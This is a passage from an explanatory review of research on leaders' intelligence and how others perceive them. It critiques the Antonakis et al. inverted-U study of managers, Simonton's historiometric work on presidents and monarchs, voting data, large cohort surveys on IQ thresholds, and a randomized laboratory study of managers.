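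Antonakis et al. expected a U-shape for the three unfavorable styles, with colleagues reporting the most bad leadership from managers at either extreme of intelligence, but found no significant effect of intelligence on any of them. This counts against the idea that people simply dislike very clever bosses, because dislike should raise the bad ratings as well as lower the good ones. Fradera interprets the result as showing that very smart managers struggled with good habits rather than falling into bad ones. The scales may also partly explain the null result. Colleagues rarely reported that managers avoided leadership (the average was 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 4), which left little room for differences.

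### Too many predictors for the sample?

The full model had 39 predictors. Nine were for the managers' own characteristics, including intelligence and its square, and thirty were for company, country and year. With this many predictors for 171 managers, a model can fit chance patterns in the data.

Antonakis and colleagues replied with several checks. In one, they generated 5,000 data sets of pure noise with the same number of managers and predictors. Models fitted to the noise explained 23% of the variance on average, compared with 55% for the model fitted to the real data. This shows that the model as a whole explains more variance than expected by chance, but not that the squared term does, since company and country account for much of the 55%.

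The researchers also predicted each manager's ratings from a model fitted to all the others. The average error was 0.333 rating points with intelligence in the model and 0.370 without it, so leaving intelligence out increased the error by 11%. Neither model predicted well. Ratings of the seven styles in this check had an average SD of 0.41, and if they are roughly normal, guessing the average for every manager would also give an average error of about 0.33.

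Antonakis and colleagues also ran a more persuasive check, in which they dropped the thirty variables for company, country and year and used the full sample. The squared term was still negative for all ten favorable styles, and significant at 5% for eight of them, so the bend doesn't depend on the large number of controls. It doesn't depend on the highest scorer either, because removing that person made it stronger.

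The researchers justified the lenient 10% significance level by the difficulty of detecting curved effects. The choice made little difference, because only one of the eight bends needed it to count as significant. In the analysis of all 379 managers with the full controls, six of the ten bends were significant, all at 5%. Both counts exaggerate the evidence, because colleagues who rate a manager highly on one favorable style tend to do so on the rest. Two combined scales, one for the transformational styles and one for the instrumental styles, provide a clearer test. Both had a significant bend, with p-values of about .01, and their peaks were at IQs of 121 and 118.

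The hypothesis came from a theory published in 1985, so Antonakis and colleagues had less room to invent one that fit the data. But they don't mention registering their analysis in advance, and Antonakis and House had already used some of the same data in a 2014 article on a different question.

### Nobody tested the group

Simonton's theory concerns the gap between a leader's intelligence and the group's, but this study measured only the leaders' intelligence. The predicted peak of 124 assumes that subordinates average 106. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated that average by four points, which would explain why the observed peak was lower than predicted.

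Antonakis and colleagues may equally have underestimated the raters' average intelligence, since the raters included peers and bosses, who are presumably more like the managers themselves. If subordinates averaged 106 and everyone else 111, the raters as a whole averaged about 108, and the peak should have been at 126. Their other explanation is that these managers leaned toward social goals. In support, they note that agreeable managers got much better ratings, while conscientiousness made little difference.

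Antonakis and colleagues don't report two comparisons that would have been stronger tests of Simonton's theory. In the theory, the people who can't follow a leader are mostly subordinates, while the likely critics are peers and bosses, so the groups' ratings should peak at different levels of leader intelligence. The theory also predicts a higher peak in more intelligent groups. Antonakis and colleagues do cite evidence for a higher peak among chief executives, which is that people in the top 1% of intelligence are overrepresented at the head of Fortune 500 companies, but this shows who gets the job rather than how colleagues rate them.

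### Who becomes a manager

Someone with a modest intelligence test score who becomes a manager probably has other strengths, such as tact, while a very bright person may be promoted without them. Intelligence and tact will then be negatively related among managers even if they are unrelated in the population. Very bright managers might get poor ratings for their lack of tact, and a researcher who hadn't measured tact would wrongly attribute those ratings to their intelligence.

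Antonakis and colleagues partly answer this objection. None of the companies reported using intelligence scores for selection, the scores were roughly normally distributed, and the regression controlled for personality and age. They also argue that a restricted range of intelligence makes a curvilinear relation harder to detect. But a company can select for intelligence without a test by promoting people who solve problems well, and a self-report questionnaire leaves out much of what makes a good manager.

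The simplest version of the objection predicts the wrong shape. Suppose intelligence and social skill are independent, and a company promotes anyone whose scores on the two, in standard deviations, add up to more than 1. Suppose also that colleagues' ratings equal social skill plus half of intelligence.

| Intelligence (SDs above average) | Social skill needed for promotion | Average social skill of those promoted | Average rating |
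|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2.37 | 1.87 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.06 | 1.56 |

The advantage in social skill shrinks fastest at the low end of the intelligence range and barely changes at the top. As intelligence increases, ratings therefore fall first and rise later, the reverse of what Antonakis and colleagues found. For selection to produce an inverted U, companies would have to relax their standards for social skill mainly for the very brightest candidates. This could happen if, for example, an insurer put its best actuary in charge of a department even though the actuary had no interest in managing people. Colleagues would then have good reason to give low ratings, but the cause would be the promotion policy. To rule this out, researchers would need to follow people from before their promotion.

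### A decline or a plateau

A parabola cannot level off, so if ratings rise and then stay flat, the best-fitting parabola may still turn down. Uri Simonsohn, a behavioral scientist, has argued for years that this makes quadratic regression unsuitable for testing inverted-U claims. In some simulations in his *Two Lines* (2018), quadratic regression indicates a U-shape 100% of the time when the true relationship is a logarithmic curve, which never stops rising.

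In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) discusses a survey in which supervisors seemed to find employees most creative if they used AI moderately. The lowest band of AI use held 38% of the data and the highest less than 10%. When he removed the lowest band, the decline among heavy users disappeared, although their data had not changed. A steep rise among people who hardly used AI had produced the apparent decline.

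Something similar could have happened with the managers. Suppose that ratings rise steadily up to a score of k, in SDs from the average manager, and are completely flat beyond it. If scores follow a bell curve, least squares gives b₁ = Φ(k) and b₂ = −φ(k)/2, where φ(k) is the height of the curve at k. The parabola then peaks at:

$$x_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\Phi(k)}{\varphi(k)}$$

For k = −0.75 (an IQ of about 101 in this sample), the fitted peak is at 0.227/0.301, or 0.75 SDs above the mean (an IQ of 120). A quadratic regression could therefore put the peak where Antonakis et al. found it even if colleagues rated managers with IQs of 101 and 145 exactly alike.

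A plateau could produce a peak in the fitted parabola if ratings rose at the low end and then levelled off abruptly. Testing managers in English could have created this pattern. Managers who struggled with English would score badly, and they might also be less impressive at multinational companies where 78% of the raters chose to answer in English. The controls for country remove only average differences between countries, not differences in fluency between managers in the same country. A smoother plateau would not produce a similar peak. If the true curve were Simonton's Model 1, in which influence depends only on superiority, with a group average of 106, the fitted parabola would peak more than six SDs above the average manager. The bend is therefore evidence against Model 1, even if it can't establish that ratings decline.

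As an alternative, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2014), in *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges*, proposed testing for the decline directly by splitting the data at the parabola's peak and fitting a straight line to each side. Researchers who had reported that too many star players hurt sports teams then ran this test on their own data. The line after the peak fell significantly in basketball (p = .026) but not in soccer (p = .53), although the quadratic term had been significant in both sports.

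Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, later found in simulations that splitting at the parabola's peak was the least powerful of the methods he tried, meaning that it missed real U-shapes most often. The current procedure, as the documentation for the *twolines* software describes it, works as follows:

1. Fit a flexible curve to the data and find its highest point away from the edges.
2. Starting from there, move the split so that the weaker of the two lines gets more data at the expense of the stronger. Simonsohn calls this step "Robin Hood."
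3. Fit a separate straight line on each side, without forcing the two to meet.
4. Accept an inverted U only if the first line rises, the second falls, and each slope is significant on its own.

The lines don't have to match the true shape, since each one only estimates the average slope on its side. Antonakis and colleagues did not run this test. Simonsohn published the improved version two months after their article, though the 2014 version was available. The article's calculation of the slope at a score of 35 can't replace the test, because it relies on the fitted parabola and so assumes the shape in question.

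The test might have been inconclusive with these data. The scores of the 38 or so managers above the peak have an SD of only about 3 Wonderlic points, so the slope of the second line would have a standard error of roughly 0.3. To reach significance, that slope would have to average about −0.6, as steep as the published slope at a score of 35. If the true average slope is −0.3, a study would need around 300 managers above the peak, and about 1,400 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

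### After publication

No replication or reanalysis of the study seems to have appeared by December 2026. Antonakis appears to have turned to other subjects, mainly charisma and research methods. The publication list in his *Curriculum Vitae* (Antonakis, 2025) includes no follow-up on leaders' intelligence among the articles from 2021 to 2024. He and his coauthors had called for larger and more diverse samples before anyone drew definite conclusions about the curve or its peak.

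Paul Sackett, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who took no part in the research, told Scientific American that the paper was interesting and thoughtful. He thought it would be wrong to conclude that companies should not hire leaders with high IQs, and that researchers instead need to find out what such leaders do that lowers followers' opinion of them. In the same article, Antonakis recommends that smart leaders use their intelligence to think up metaphors that persuade and inspire, as Barack Obama did. His advice assumes that the problem is how these leaders communicate. The study did not record how the managers spoke or whether their colleagues understood them, so the advice is based on the theory and not on the ratings.

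## Studies of American presidents and European monarchs

Past presidents and monarchs left no intelligence test scores, so researchers estimate their intelligence through historiometry, the statistical study of historical persons using measures taken from biographies and other records. They compare these estimates with outcomes such as vote counts and the judgments of several hundred historians. Simonton has worked in this field since the 1970s, and his results for presidents fit poorly with his 1985 theory. Experts' ratings keep rising with intellect, and only the popular vote shows anything like the predicted loss.

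### Three ways to score the dead

In 1926 the psychologist Catharine Cox published IQ estimates for 301 eminent creators and leaders. Her raters used chronologies of each person's youth to compare the age of each accomplishment with the age at which an average child would manage it. Like Hollingworth, Cox used IQ to mean the ratio of mental age to actual age.

Cox estimated two IQs for each person, one for the years up to about 17 and one for the years from then to 26. She gave each in a raw version and in a version corrected for unreliable records. The correction can be as large as 30 points, which is how much it raises the childhood IQs of John Adams and James Madison, from 120 to 150. Simonton (2006) suggests in *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership* that the corrected scores may be too high. Only eight presidents were famous enough for Cox's sample: Washington,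 John Adams, Jefferson, Madison, John Quincy Adams, Jackson, Lincoln and Grant.

The second method covers many more presidents. In *Presidential personality* (Simonton, 1986), a research team extracted descriptions of 39 presidents from reference works and removed all identifying details. Separate raters then marked which of 300 adjectives fit each anonymous profile. They agreed well enough on 110 of the adjectives, and a factor analysis, which groups items that tend to occur together, reduced these to 14 dimensions. Simonton named one of them Intellectual Brilliance.

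The name "Intellectual Brilliance" suits the dimension, which is broader than intelligence. Simonton (2018), in *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, lists how strongly each adjective is tied to it. "Wide interests" (.85) and "artistic" (.84) come first, followed by "inventive" (.76) and "curious" (.74). "Intelligent" is in the middle at .64, and "wise" is at .46. A president who reasoned superbly about law and finance but had no other interests would probably score lower on this dimension than an IQ test would suggest.

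The third method relies on biographers. The psychologists Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer asked experts on each president to complete a 240-item personality questionnaire describing him as he was before he took office. *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) reports that 121 experts supplied 177 ratings, an average of 4.2 per president, although some presidents had 13 raters and others none. The relevant trait is openness to experience, a receptiveness to new ideas, art, feelings and activities that tends to go with intelligence in the general population. Usable scores exist for 32 presidents.

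Simonton argues that because the three methods agree, they measure much the same thing. Intellectual Brilliance correlates .69 with Openness and between .70 and .82 with Cox's four IQs. The .69 is fairly solid, but the correlations with Cox's IQs are based on eight men, and with so few cases a correlation of .70 is compatible with a true value from about zero to .94.

### Thirty-four IQs from a formula

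Simonton had to fill in IQs for the other 34 presidents to cover everyone from Washington to George W. Bush. He used an expectation-maximization algorithm, which estimates how the six measures (four IQs, Intellectual Brilliance and Openness) vary together, replaces each missing score with the value that these relations predict, and then estimates the relations again from the completed table. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

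Simonton does not print the resulting rule, but his table is regular enough to recover it. For the lowest of the four IQs, the uncorrected one for childhood, the following formula reproduces the filled-in values to within about a quarter of a point:

$$\text{IQ} \approx 114.3 + 4.3B + 0.207O$$

Here B is Intellectual Brilliance, in SDs from the average president, and O is Openness on a scale from 0 to 100. John F. Kennedy, with B = 1.8 and O = 82, has an estimated IQ of 114.3 + 7.7 + 17.0 = 139. The calculation uses no information about his childhood. The estimate means only that, judging by the eight presidents whom Cox scored, a president with Kennedy's B and O would be expected to have an IQ of about 139.

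For those eight presidents, the formula's estimates differ from Cox's figures by about 9 points on average and by 25 in the worst case, John Quincy Adams. Errors for the other presidents are probably larger, because the formula was derived from these eight. The eight are also a poor basis for generalizing, because Cox chose people for their fame. Simonton reports a test that found no sign that the missing scores differ systematically from the known ones (p = .284), but a test with so few complete cases would detect only a large bias.

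| President | Intellectual Brilliance | Openness | Range of the four IQs | Source of the IQs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J. Q. Adams | 1.2 | 98 | 165–175 | Cox |
| Jefferson | 3.1 | 99 | 145–160 | Cox |
| Lincoln | 0.8 | 95 | 125–150 | Cox |
| Kennedy | 1.8 | 82 | 139–160 | formula |
| Harding | −2.0 | 10 | 108–140 | formula |
| G. W. Bush | −0.7 (filled in) | 0 | 111–139 | formula |

Bush's figures are the least reliable because he had no score for Intellectual Brilliance and all his other figures derive from a single score of zero for Openness. Rubenzer and Faschingbauer usually relied on biographers' ratings, but none of the few biographers available for Bush had returned the questionnaire in time. They therefore read biographies and rated him themselves, and they warned readers to be cautious. Simonton defends the low score by pointing to an independent analysis of Bush's speeches, which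 found that he seldom weighed more than one point of view. The IQ estimates are still far above the 91 that an internet hoax gave him in 2001.

The order of the top two presidents in the table depends on the measure. Adams has the highest IQ of all 42, and his range does not overlap with Jefferson's, but Jefferson is almost two SDs ahead on Intellectual Brilliance. Simonton thinks both results are right, because Adams was the more precocious child and Jefferson had the more wide-ranging mind.

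Precocity depends partly on opportunity, however. At fourteen, Adams traveled to St. Petersburg as secretary and French interpreter to an American envoy. This was remarkable for a boy, but few boys had a father in the diplomatic service. Educated families also keep letters and diaries, so raters later have more accomplishments to count. Cox corrected for uneven records, which raised the estimate of Lincoln's childhood IQ from 125 to 145, but her correction can't account for unequal access to tutors. Simonton himself concluded in 1976 that the correlation Cox had found between IQ and eminence was an artifact of uneven data and of how her sample was spread over time.

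### Ratings of greatness

The outcome in most of this research is "presidential greatness," an average of expert ratings. In *Personal and Situational Factors Predicting Greatness Ratings of US Presidents*, Simonton traces the surveys back to 1948, when 55 experts put Lincoln first and Harding last. A 1962 survey of 75 experts put the same two presidents first and last. The 2006 article combines twelve such sources, which agree so closely that their average has a reliability of .99.

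Ratings of a president's greatness are opinions, even when the raters agree, and don't measure results. They are a form of perceived effectiveness, although the raters are scholars with hindsight, not the people the president led. The ratings correlate .97 with experts' ratings of a president's accomplishments, which are also opinions.

Intellectual Brilliance correlates .56 with greatness, Openness correlates .34, and the four IQ estimates correlate between .31 and .35. With about 40 presidents, the 95% confidence interval is roughly .30 to .74 for a correlation of .56 and .04 to .59 for a correlation of .34. Greatness therefore almost certainly rises with Intellectual Brilliance, but the evidence for IQ is much weaker.

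The IQ correlations aren't independent confirmation either. For 34 of the 42 presidents, "IQ" is a blend of Openness and Intellectual Brilliance, both of which Simonton had already correlated with greatness. The formula above gives more weight to Openness, the weaker predictor of greatness. One SD of Openness adds about 6 IQ points, compared with about 4 for Intellectual Brilliance. A result so close to the .34 for Openness is therefore unsurprising.

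Simonton also tested whether Intellectual Brilliance still predicts greatness when other predictors are included. The five others he settled on were years in office, years as a wartime commander, assassination, scandal and having been a war hero. In the 1986 study, all six together explained 82% of the variation in greatness, compared with 77% without Intellectual Brilliance. In the 2006 version, Intellectual Brilliance has a weight of .29, meaning that a president one SD higher in it gets ratings about 0.29 SDs higher if the other predictors are equal. The weight has ranged from .16 to .29 across Simonton's later studies.

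Assassination has a weight of .24 in the same equation, nearly as much as Intellectual Brilliance. Being assassinated doesn't make a president govern better, so a good part of greatness must be reputation. Lilienfeld and colleagues found that a bold, socially dominant personality was also associated with better ratings, and that most of these associations survived controls for Intellectual Brilliance and several other traits. Rubenzer (2004), in *New Study*, names assertiveness as the most important indicator of success. The biographers in his study also rated directly how bright the presidents were, and these ratings were associated with greatness, although Andrew Jackson and Harry Truman ranked low on brightness and well on performance.

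### Does greatness ever turn down?

In a footnote to the 2006 article, Simonton cites his 1986 study as showing that greatness has a positive linear relation to Intellectual Brilliance, not an inverted-U one. In 2018 he calls the relation "strictly positive linear." This finding, from the person who proposed the theory, was the most direct evidence against a general inverted U before the study of managers.

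The result applies to Intellectual Brilliance. For the IQ estimates, the 2006 article gives only correlations, which don't show whether the relation is curved. In Scientific American's *How Smart Should the President Be?*, the psychologist David Hambrick blurs this distinction by describing the relation between IQ and greatness as a straight line. The distinction matters most at the top of the scale, where the two measures place different presidents. John Quincy Adams has the highest estimated IQ but usually gets ratings only slightly above average, while Jefferson, who has the highest Intellectual Brilliance, usually ranks in the top four.

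About 40 cases are too few to settle the shape of the relation. Jefferson scores 3.1, and Kennedy, the next highest, scores 1.8. In a quadratic regression on the 39 original scores, Jefferson provides about half of the information about whether the line bends, and Harding, the lowest scorer, provides about a sixth. If historians rated Jefferson lower, the data might well suggest a peak.

The sample of presidents is also too small to reliably detect a modest curve. Among the managers, the squared term for intelligence explained a further 3.4% of the variation in ratings. A conventional significance test would miss a curve of that size in the presidential data about seven times in ten. Simonton's finding is therefore stronger evidence against a steep decline in greatness at high intelligence than against a mild one.

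Presidents are a selected group, which usually makes a relation harder to see, but here selection mostly removes the lower end of the IQ range, and the hypothesis is about the upper end. Even on the lowest of the four IQ estimates, presidents average 121, slightly above the 119 at which influence should peak in a population that averages 100. On the highest, they average 147 with a minimum of 130, so every president is past the peak. If experts judged presidents as Simonton's average followers would, presidents' ratings should fall as IQ rises over much of this range.

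Experts are not average followers, though. In Model 4 of the theory, perceived effectiveness depends on the leader's intelligence relative to that of the group judging the leader. If the historians and political scientists have an average IQ of 125 (an invented but plausible figure), their favorite president should have an IQ of about 144. On the lowest set of estimates, only Jefferson and John Quincy Adams are above that, so the theory would predict that ratings rise with IQ for almost all the others. The absence of a downturn in expert ratings is thus good evidence that high intelligence does not damage a president's reputation among scholars, but much weaker evidence about the president's reputation among the public.

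According to Simonton, the political scientist Jeffrey Cohen applied the six-predictor equation in 2003 to a poll of 1,145 viewers and 58 experts, and found very similar weights for both groups. The viewers evidently did not rate presidents lower for being brilliant. But they were judging mostly dead presidents whose achievements they already knew about. They could know that Jefferson bought Louisiana, for example, without being able to follow his reasoning.

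### Do successful presidents just look brilliant?

Biographers know how each presidency turned out, so they may call a president insightful because his policies worked. In that case, his success would explain his brilliance score, not the reverse.

Simonton's main reply is that the raters who assigned the adjectives did not know whom they were rating. This prevents them from scoring Lincoln's reputation directly, unless they recognize him. But anonymity can't remove the opinion of the biographer, who knew the subject was Lincoln and chose the words accordingly.

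Two details support Simonton here. First, the adjectives most closely tied to Intellectual Brilliance are "wide interests" and "artistic", which a biographer is unlikely to infer from a successful war or a balanced budget. Second, the experts who rated Openness knew whom they were describing, yet their ratings predict greatness less well than the blind ratings do. If hindsight were the main cause of the correlation, the experts' ratings should predict greatness better, although the two measures differ in other ways too.

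He also answers the charge of bias by pointing out that neither Intellectual Brilliance nor the other estimates differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. He adds that historians' ratings of character and integrity are only weakly related to greatness, so they do not simply give presidents they admire high marks for everything.

Bias could also enter through the greatness ratings, since historians are intellectuals and may favor presidents who resemble them. In a 1986 experiment, Simonton told college students how intelligent anonymous leaders were and how they stood on the other five predictors in his equation. The students' ratings correlated .84 with the historians' ratings, and the students weighted the six predictors roughly as the historians did.

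In the experiment, students who knew almost nothing about a leader thought more highly of him when they read that he was intelligent. This undermines the use of greatness ratings as evidence that brilliant presidents govern better, because some of the correlation between intelligence and rated greatness may come from a shared stereotype of great leaders. The result also counts against a general dislike of intelligent leaders. The experiment can't test whether very intelligent leaders seem less effective because they are hard to understand, since the students only read that a leader was intelligent and never had to understand him.

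### Monarchs

Data on hereditary monarchs avoid one weakness of the presidential data, because monarchs get the job by birth and voters or parties do not weed out the dull ones. Simonton studied 342 monarchs from 14 European nations in articles published in 1983 and 1984. He used and extended intelligence ratings that Frederick Adams Woods had made in 1906 from the adjectives in biographical entries.

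Monarchs' rated intelligence correlated .67 with rated leadership, .32 with eminence and .13 with historical activity, a count of the notable events in a reign. The .67 correlation is the least trustworthy. Simonton acknowledges that the raters knew which monarchs they were rating, so a famous name like Frederick the Great could raise the scores for both intelligence and leadership. The count of events is less open to this problem, and its correlation with intelligence is small, but it doesn't measure success because a lost war counts as much as a won one.

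In the 1984 article, Simonton found a J-curve between monarchs' intelligence and their eminence. Fame is fairly flat or dips slightly at low levels of intelligence and climbs steeply at high ones, which is nearly the opposite of an inverted U. But eminence is different from approval. About two-thirds of the differences in fame came from the number of events during the reign, with good and bad events counting about equally, and very wicked monarchs were famous along with very virtuous ones. These results provide little evidence about whether subjects turn away from a ruler they can't understand, since a king with an unusual mind could lose his subjects' affection and still keep his throne and his fame.

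### The landslide finding

Elections come closer to the original claim because the judges are ordinary people judging at the time. In the footnote where he rejects the inverted U for greatness, Simonton adds that highly intelligent presidents are much less likely to win by a landslide, citing his 1987 book *Why Presidents Succeed*. The 2018 article reports a correlation of −.36 between Intellectual Brilliance and the winner's margin in the popular vote, and credits this figure to the 1986 study. At face value, this resembles Gibb's contrast between governing well and pleasing the crowd.

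A correlation of −.36 is moderate and would account for about 13% of the variance in margins. Neither article reports how many presidents it is based on, but the number can't be large. Of the 39 with original scores, the first five took office before there was a national popular vote, and another five (Tyler, Fillmore, Andrew Johnson, Arthur and Ford) never won a presidential election. For the remaining 29, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.64 to just above zero, so the correlation narrowly misses significance at the 5% level.

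A rough check using published election returns gives a correlation of about −.28 between the 29 scores and each president's margin at his first win, fairly close to Simonton's figure. Simonton may have treated repeat winners differently. Counting all 41 elections from 1824 to 1984 separately gives about −.18.

Almost all of this correlation comes from Harding and Calvin Coolidge, who have the two lowest scores among the 29 and won by 26 and 25 percentage points, the two largest first-time margins. Without them, the correlation is zero by either way of counting. There is no consistent penalty among the six with the highest scores. Theodore Roosevelt won by 19 points, Franklin Roosevelt by 18 and Woodrow Wilson by 14. Kennedy and James Garfield barely won the popular vote, and John Quincy Adams lost it by 10 points and became president through the House of Representatives.

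The two landslides also have explanations that don't depend on voters being relieved to find a president they could understand. In 1920 Harding ran against a party that had held the White House for two terms and had lost Congress, conditions that Simonton says favor the opposition whoever its candidate is. In 1924 Coolidge ran during a boom, and a strong third-party candidate split the vote against him.

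Even a solid negative correlation would fit only the falling half of an inverted U. Presidents are mostly near or beyond the predicted peak for an average electorate, and the estimates include no presidents of below-average intelligence who could reveal a rising half. The sample also excludes losing candidates. If brilliance reduces a candidate's vote, brilliant candidates should lose more often, and the winners among them would be those with some compensating advantage, such as charm or a weak opponent. The penalty could then be larger than the winners' margins suggest. Testing this would require scores for the losing candidates, but Simonton's scores cover only presidents.

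*Simple method for predicting American presidential greatness from victory margin* tests a rule that predicts above-average greatness for presidents who win by a large margin in periods of "public purpose" and for those who win narrowly in periods of private interest. Under this rule, a large margin alone is not an early sign of greatness. Because popularity on election day and later reputation are separate outcomes, intellect could in principle help one and hurt the other.

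Survey data suggest that voters favor candidates who seem intelligent rather than penalizing them. Cohen (2018), in *Voters and presidential intelligence*, used data on 5,965 respondents to the American National Election Studies from 1980 to 2008. After controls for other influences on the vote, the largest possible difference in how intelligent the two candidates seemed was associated with an increase of about 10 percentage points in the probability of voting for the one who seemed smarter. The true effect could be smaller, because partisans may credit their own candidate with more intelligence and the controls might not remove all of that bias.

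But voters aren't very good at judging who is intelligent. In a larger sample of 13,276 respondents, Cohen found a correlation of only .24 between voters' perceptions of presidents' intelligence and experts' ratings of it. A candidate can therefore gain votes by seeming clever and lose them by being hard to follow, and researchers can't separate these two effects using the vote total alone.

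## Tests for a ceiling in large surveys and experiments

Votes, historians' rankings and colleagues' questionnaires record opinions of leaders. Many people also believe that extra intelligence stops improving a person's actual achievements above a certain level, usually an IQ of 120, which about 9% of people exceed. Warne (2025), in *Is Very High Intelligence More Beneficial than Moderately High Intelligence?*, attributes the figure of 120 to Gladwell's *Outliers* and a 1976 article by Simonton. Other writers have put the threshold at 150, and Towers thought that IQs of around 170 might damage a person's social life.

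The threshold claim predicts that achievement levels off above an IQ of about 120, whereas Antonakis and colleagues reported that coworkers' ratings of leaders decline above about the same IQ. The similar figures make the two easy to confuse, but in Simonton's theory the IQ at which ratings peak depends on the group.

### Four cohorts followed from youth

The largest test is in Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021). *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* uses four representative surveys that measured ability in youth and recorded later occupational, educational, medical and social outcomes. The surveys covered 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, starting in 1957. The article's library keywords include income, body mass index, depression, well-being and sociability. Neither the abstract nor the keywords mention leadership or ratings by coworkers.

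Most outcomes either improved steadily with ability or had practically no relation to it. Allowing for a curved relation explained an additional 0.1% of the variance on average, compared with 3.4% in the study of managers. Nearly all the curves were either too small to matter or did not reappear in other cohorts or survey waves. Brown and colleagues found no downside to higher ability and no threshold beyond which it stopped helping.

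Such a small average doesn't rule out a large change that affects only the highest scorers, because they make up so little of the sample. If scores follow a bell curve, a representative sample of this size contains about 4,400 people with IQs above 120, 1,100 above 130 and only 66 above 145. The numbers for any single outcome would be smaller, because people drop out of long surveys and the surveys don't all ask the same questions.

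To see the size of the problem, suppose that an outcome rises by 0.3 SDs for each SD of ability up to a score of k, where the slope drops by c. The squared term then adds this much to the share of variance explained:

$$\frac{c^2\varphi(k)^2}{2}$$

As before, φ(k) is the height of the bell curve at k. The slope drops by 0.3 for a plateau and by 0.6 for a complete reversal.

| What happens to the outcome | Additional variance explained |
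|---|---|
| Levels off at an IQ of 120 | 0.12% |
| Reverses at an IQ of 120 | 0.48% |
| Levels off at an IQ of 130 | 0.01% |
| Reverses at an IQ of 130 | 0.05% |

A complete reversal at 120 would add almost five times the average that Brown and colleagues found. A plateau at 120 would add about as much as that average, and a reversal at 130 only half as much. The average also includes outcomes with almost no relation to ability, so they have little slope that could flatten or reverse. The small squared terms are good evidence against a general decline from 120, but on their own they can't exclude a plateau there or a decline confined to the top 2%.

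### People far above 120

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 2,300 people whose scores at about age 13 put them in the top 1%, which corresponds to an IQ of about 135 or more. If higher intelligence made no difference above an IQ of 120, differences within this group should not matter. According to Warne, the odds of earning a doctorate were 3.56 times as high in the top quarter of the group as in the bottom quarter. The odds ratio was 3.01 for obtaining a patent and 2.31 for an income in the top 5%. In *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, Kimberley Ferriman Robertson and colleagues conclude that differences in ability within the top 1% lead to different educational, occupational and creative outcomes decades later.

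A reader of Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* raised an objection from the writer Erik Hoel: 95% of the participants in one of these studies had used some form of academic acceleration. They may have done well partly because schools gave them special treatment. This is a fair reason not to credit everything to ability, but if nearly everyone got some acceleration, it can't easily explain the gap between the top and bottom quarters unless the highest scorers got more of it, or better versions.

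Warne, chief scientist at a company that sells an IQ test, concludes that the benefits of intelligence never plateau. The data are too limited to support this, since they cover only certain kinds of success and include very few people with extremely high IQs. He also cites a study in which neither children with IQs above 130 nor those above 144 had more social or emotional problems than children with IQs between 110 and 120. This is relevant to Hollingworth's worries, but her most troubled cases had IQs above 180.

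A Swedish study seems to support the opposite conclusion. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) studied 59,000 men with scores from a compulsory military test. Marginal Revolution's *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023) quotes their article of the same title, which found that average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then leveled off at one SD above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

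But Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how able people are at each level of pay, while the threshold claim is about how much people earn at each level of ability. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of people with an IQ of 115 get a very highly paid job, and 4% of people with an IQ of 145. About 55 times as many people have an IQ of 115 as have an IQ of 145, so in those jobs they would outnumber the people with an IQ of 145 by about 27 to one. The average ability of top earners would look modest even though extra ability still helps. The Swedish finding is also disputed. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, a reply to it, reports that the relation gets steeper near the top, whichever way one asks the question.

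Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Does IQ predict outcomes only on the "left" side*, split their sample into low, average and high scorers and found that the group in which IQ predicted best depended on the outcome. Their high group started at an IQ of 108, so the split is a weak test of a threshold at 120.

*Linear and nonlinear associations between general intelligence and personality in Project TALENT* analyzes a survey of American high school students. It reports that squared terms explained an additional 1.8% to 3.6% of the variance, on average, in a few personality traits, including leadership for boys and sociability for both sexes. This curvature is about as large as that found among the managers, so large surveys do sometimes find it. However, a squared term also improves the fit when a curve gets steeper, so the size of the improvement alone is not evidence of a downturn.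 The students also described themselves, so the results don't show what their classmates thought of them.

### Managers assigned at random

Surveys can't separate a manager's contribution from the quality of the team. A mediocre manager with excellent staff may look brilliant, and companies may give their best managers the worst departments. To avoid this problem, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues brought 555 people into a laboratory at the University of Essex and randomly assigned each manager to four teams in turn (*How Do You Find A Good Manager?*, 2024). Their 2025 paper, *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, slightly revised the estimates and added two field studies.

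Each team had a manager and two workers, who sat side by side and solved numerical, spatial and verbal problems. The manager could see how well each person had done alone on the three kinds of problem, decided who worked on which kind, and could move people at any time. The team's score was its lowest score on the three kinds, so another correct answer on a kind that was already ahead didn't raise it. Only the manager's screen displayed the team's score, and it didn't show which kind of problem was keeping the score down, so the manager had to ask.

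Before the teams met, everyone took individual tests of the same three skills. The researchers used these to predict each team's score:

$$G = \gamma_M X_M + \gamma_W X_W + \varepsilon$$

G is the team's score, X_M is the manager's problem-solving skill and X_W is the workers'. The remainder, ε, is how much better or worse the team did than predicted. With one team per manager, a positive remainder might mean good management or two workers who happened to get along. Averaging over several randomly chosen teams cancels out this luck but leaves the manager's contribution. If the scores of a manager's four teams differ from their predictions by 0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 SDs, the estimated contribution is 0.2 SDs.

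In 728 teams led by 186 managers, a manager one SD above average raised the team's score by 0.22 SDs (p = .03). Good managers kept workers off problems that could no longer raise the score, gave workers the problems they were best at, and got more correct answers from the same workers.

Intelligence was one of only two reliable predictors of a manager's contribution. The researchers measured it with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete abstract patterns (the 2024 version lists a similar test, the Culture Fair Intelligence Test). The other predictor was a game of assigning fictional workers to tasks, which the researchers call a test of economic decision-making. Among the 90 managers chosen by lottery, the correlations with contribution were .22 for the intelligence test (p = .04) and .23 for the game (p = .03). Age, sex and a test of reading emotions from people's eyes predicted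 little or nothing.

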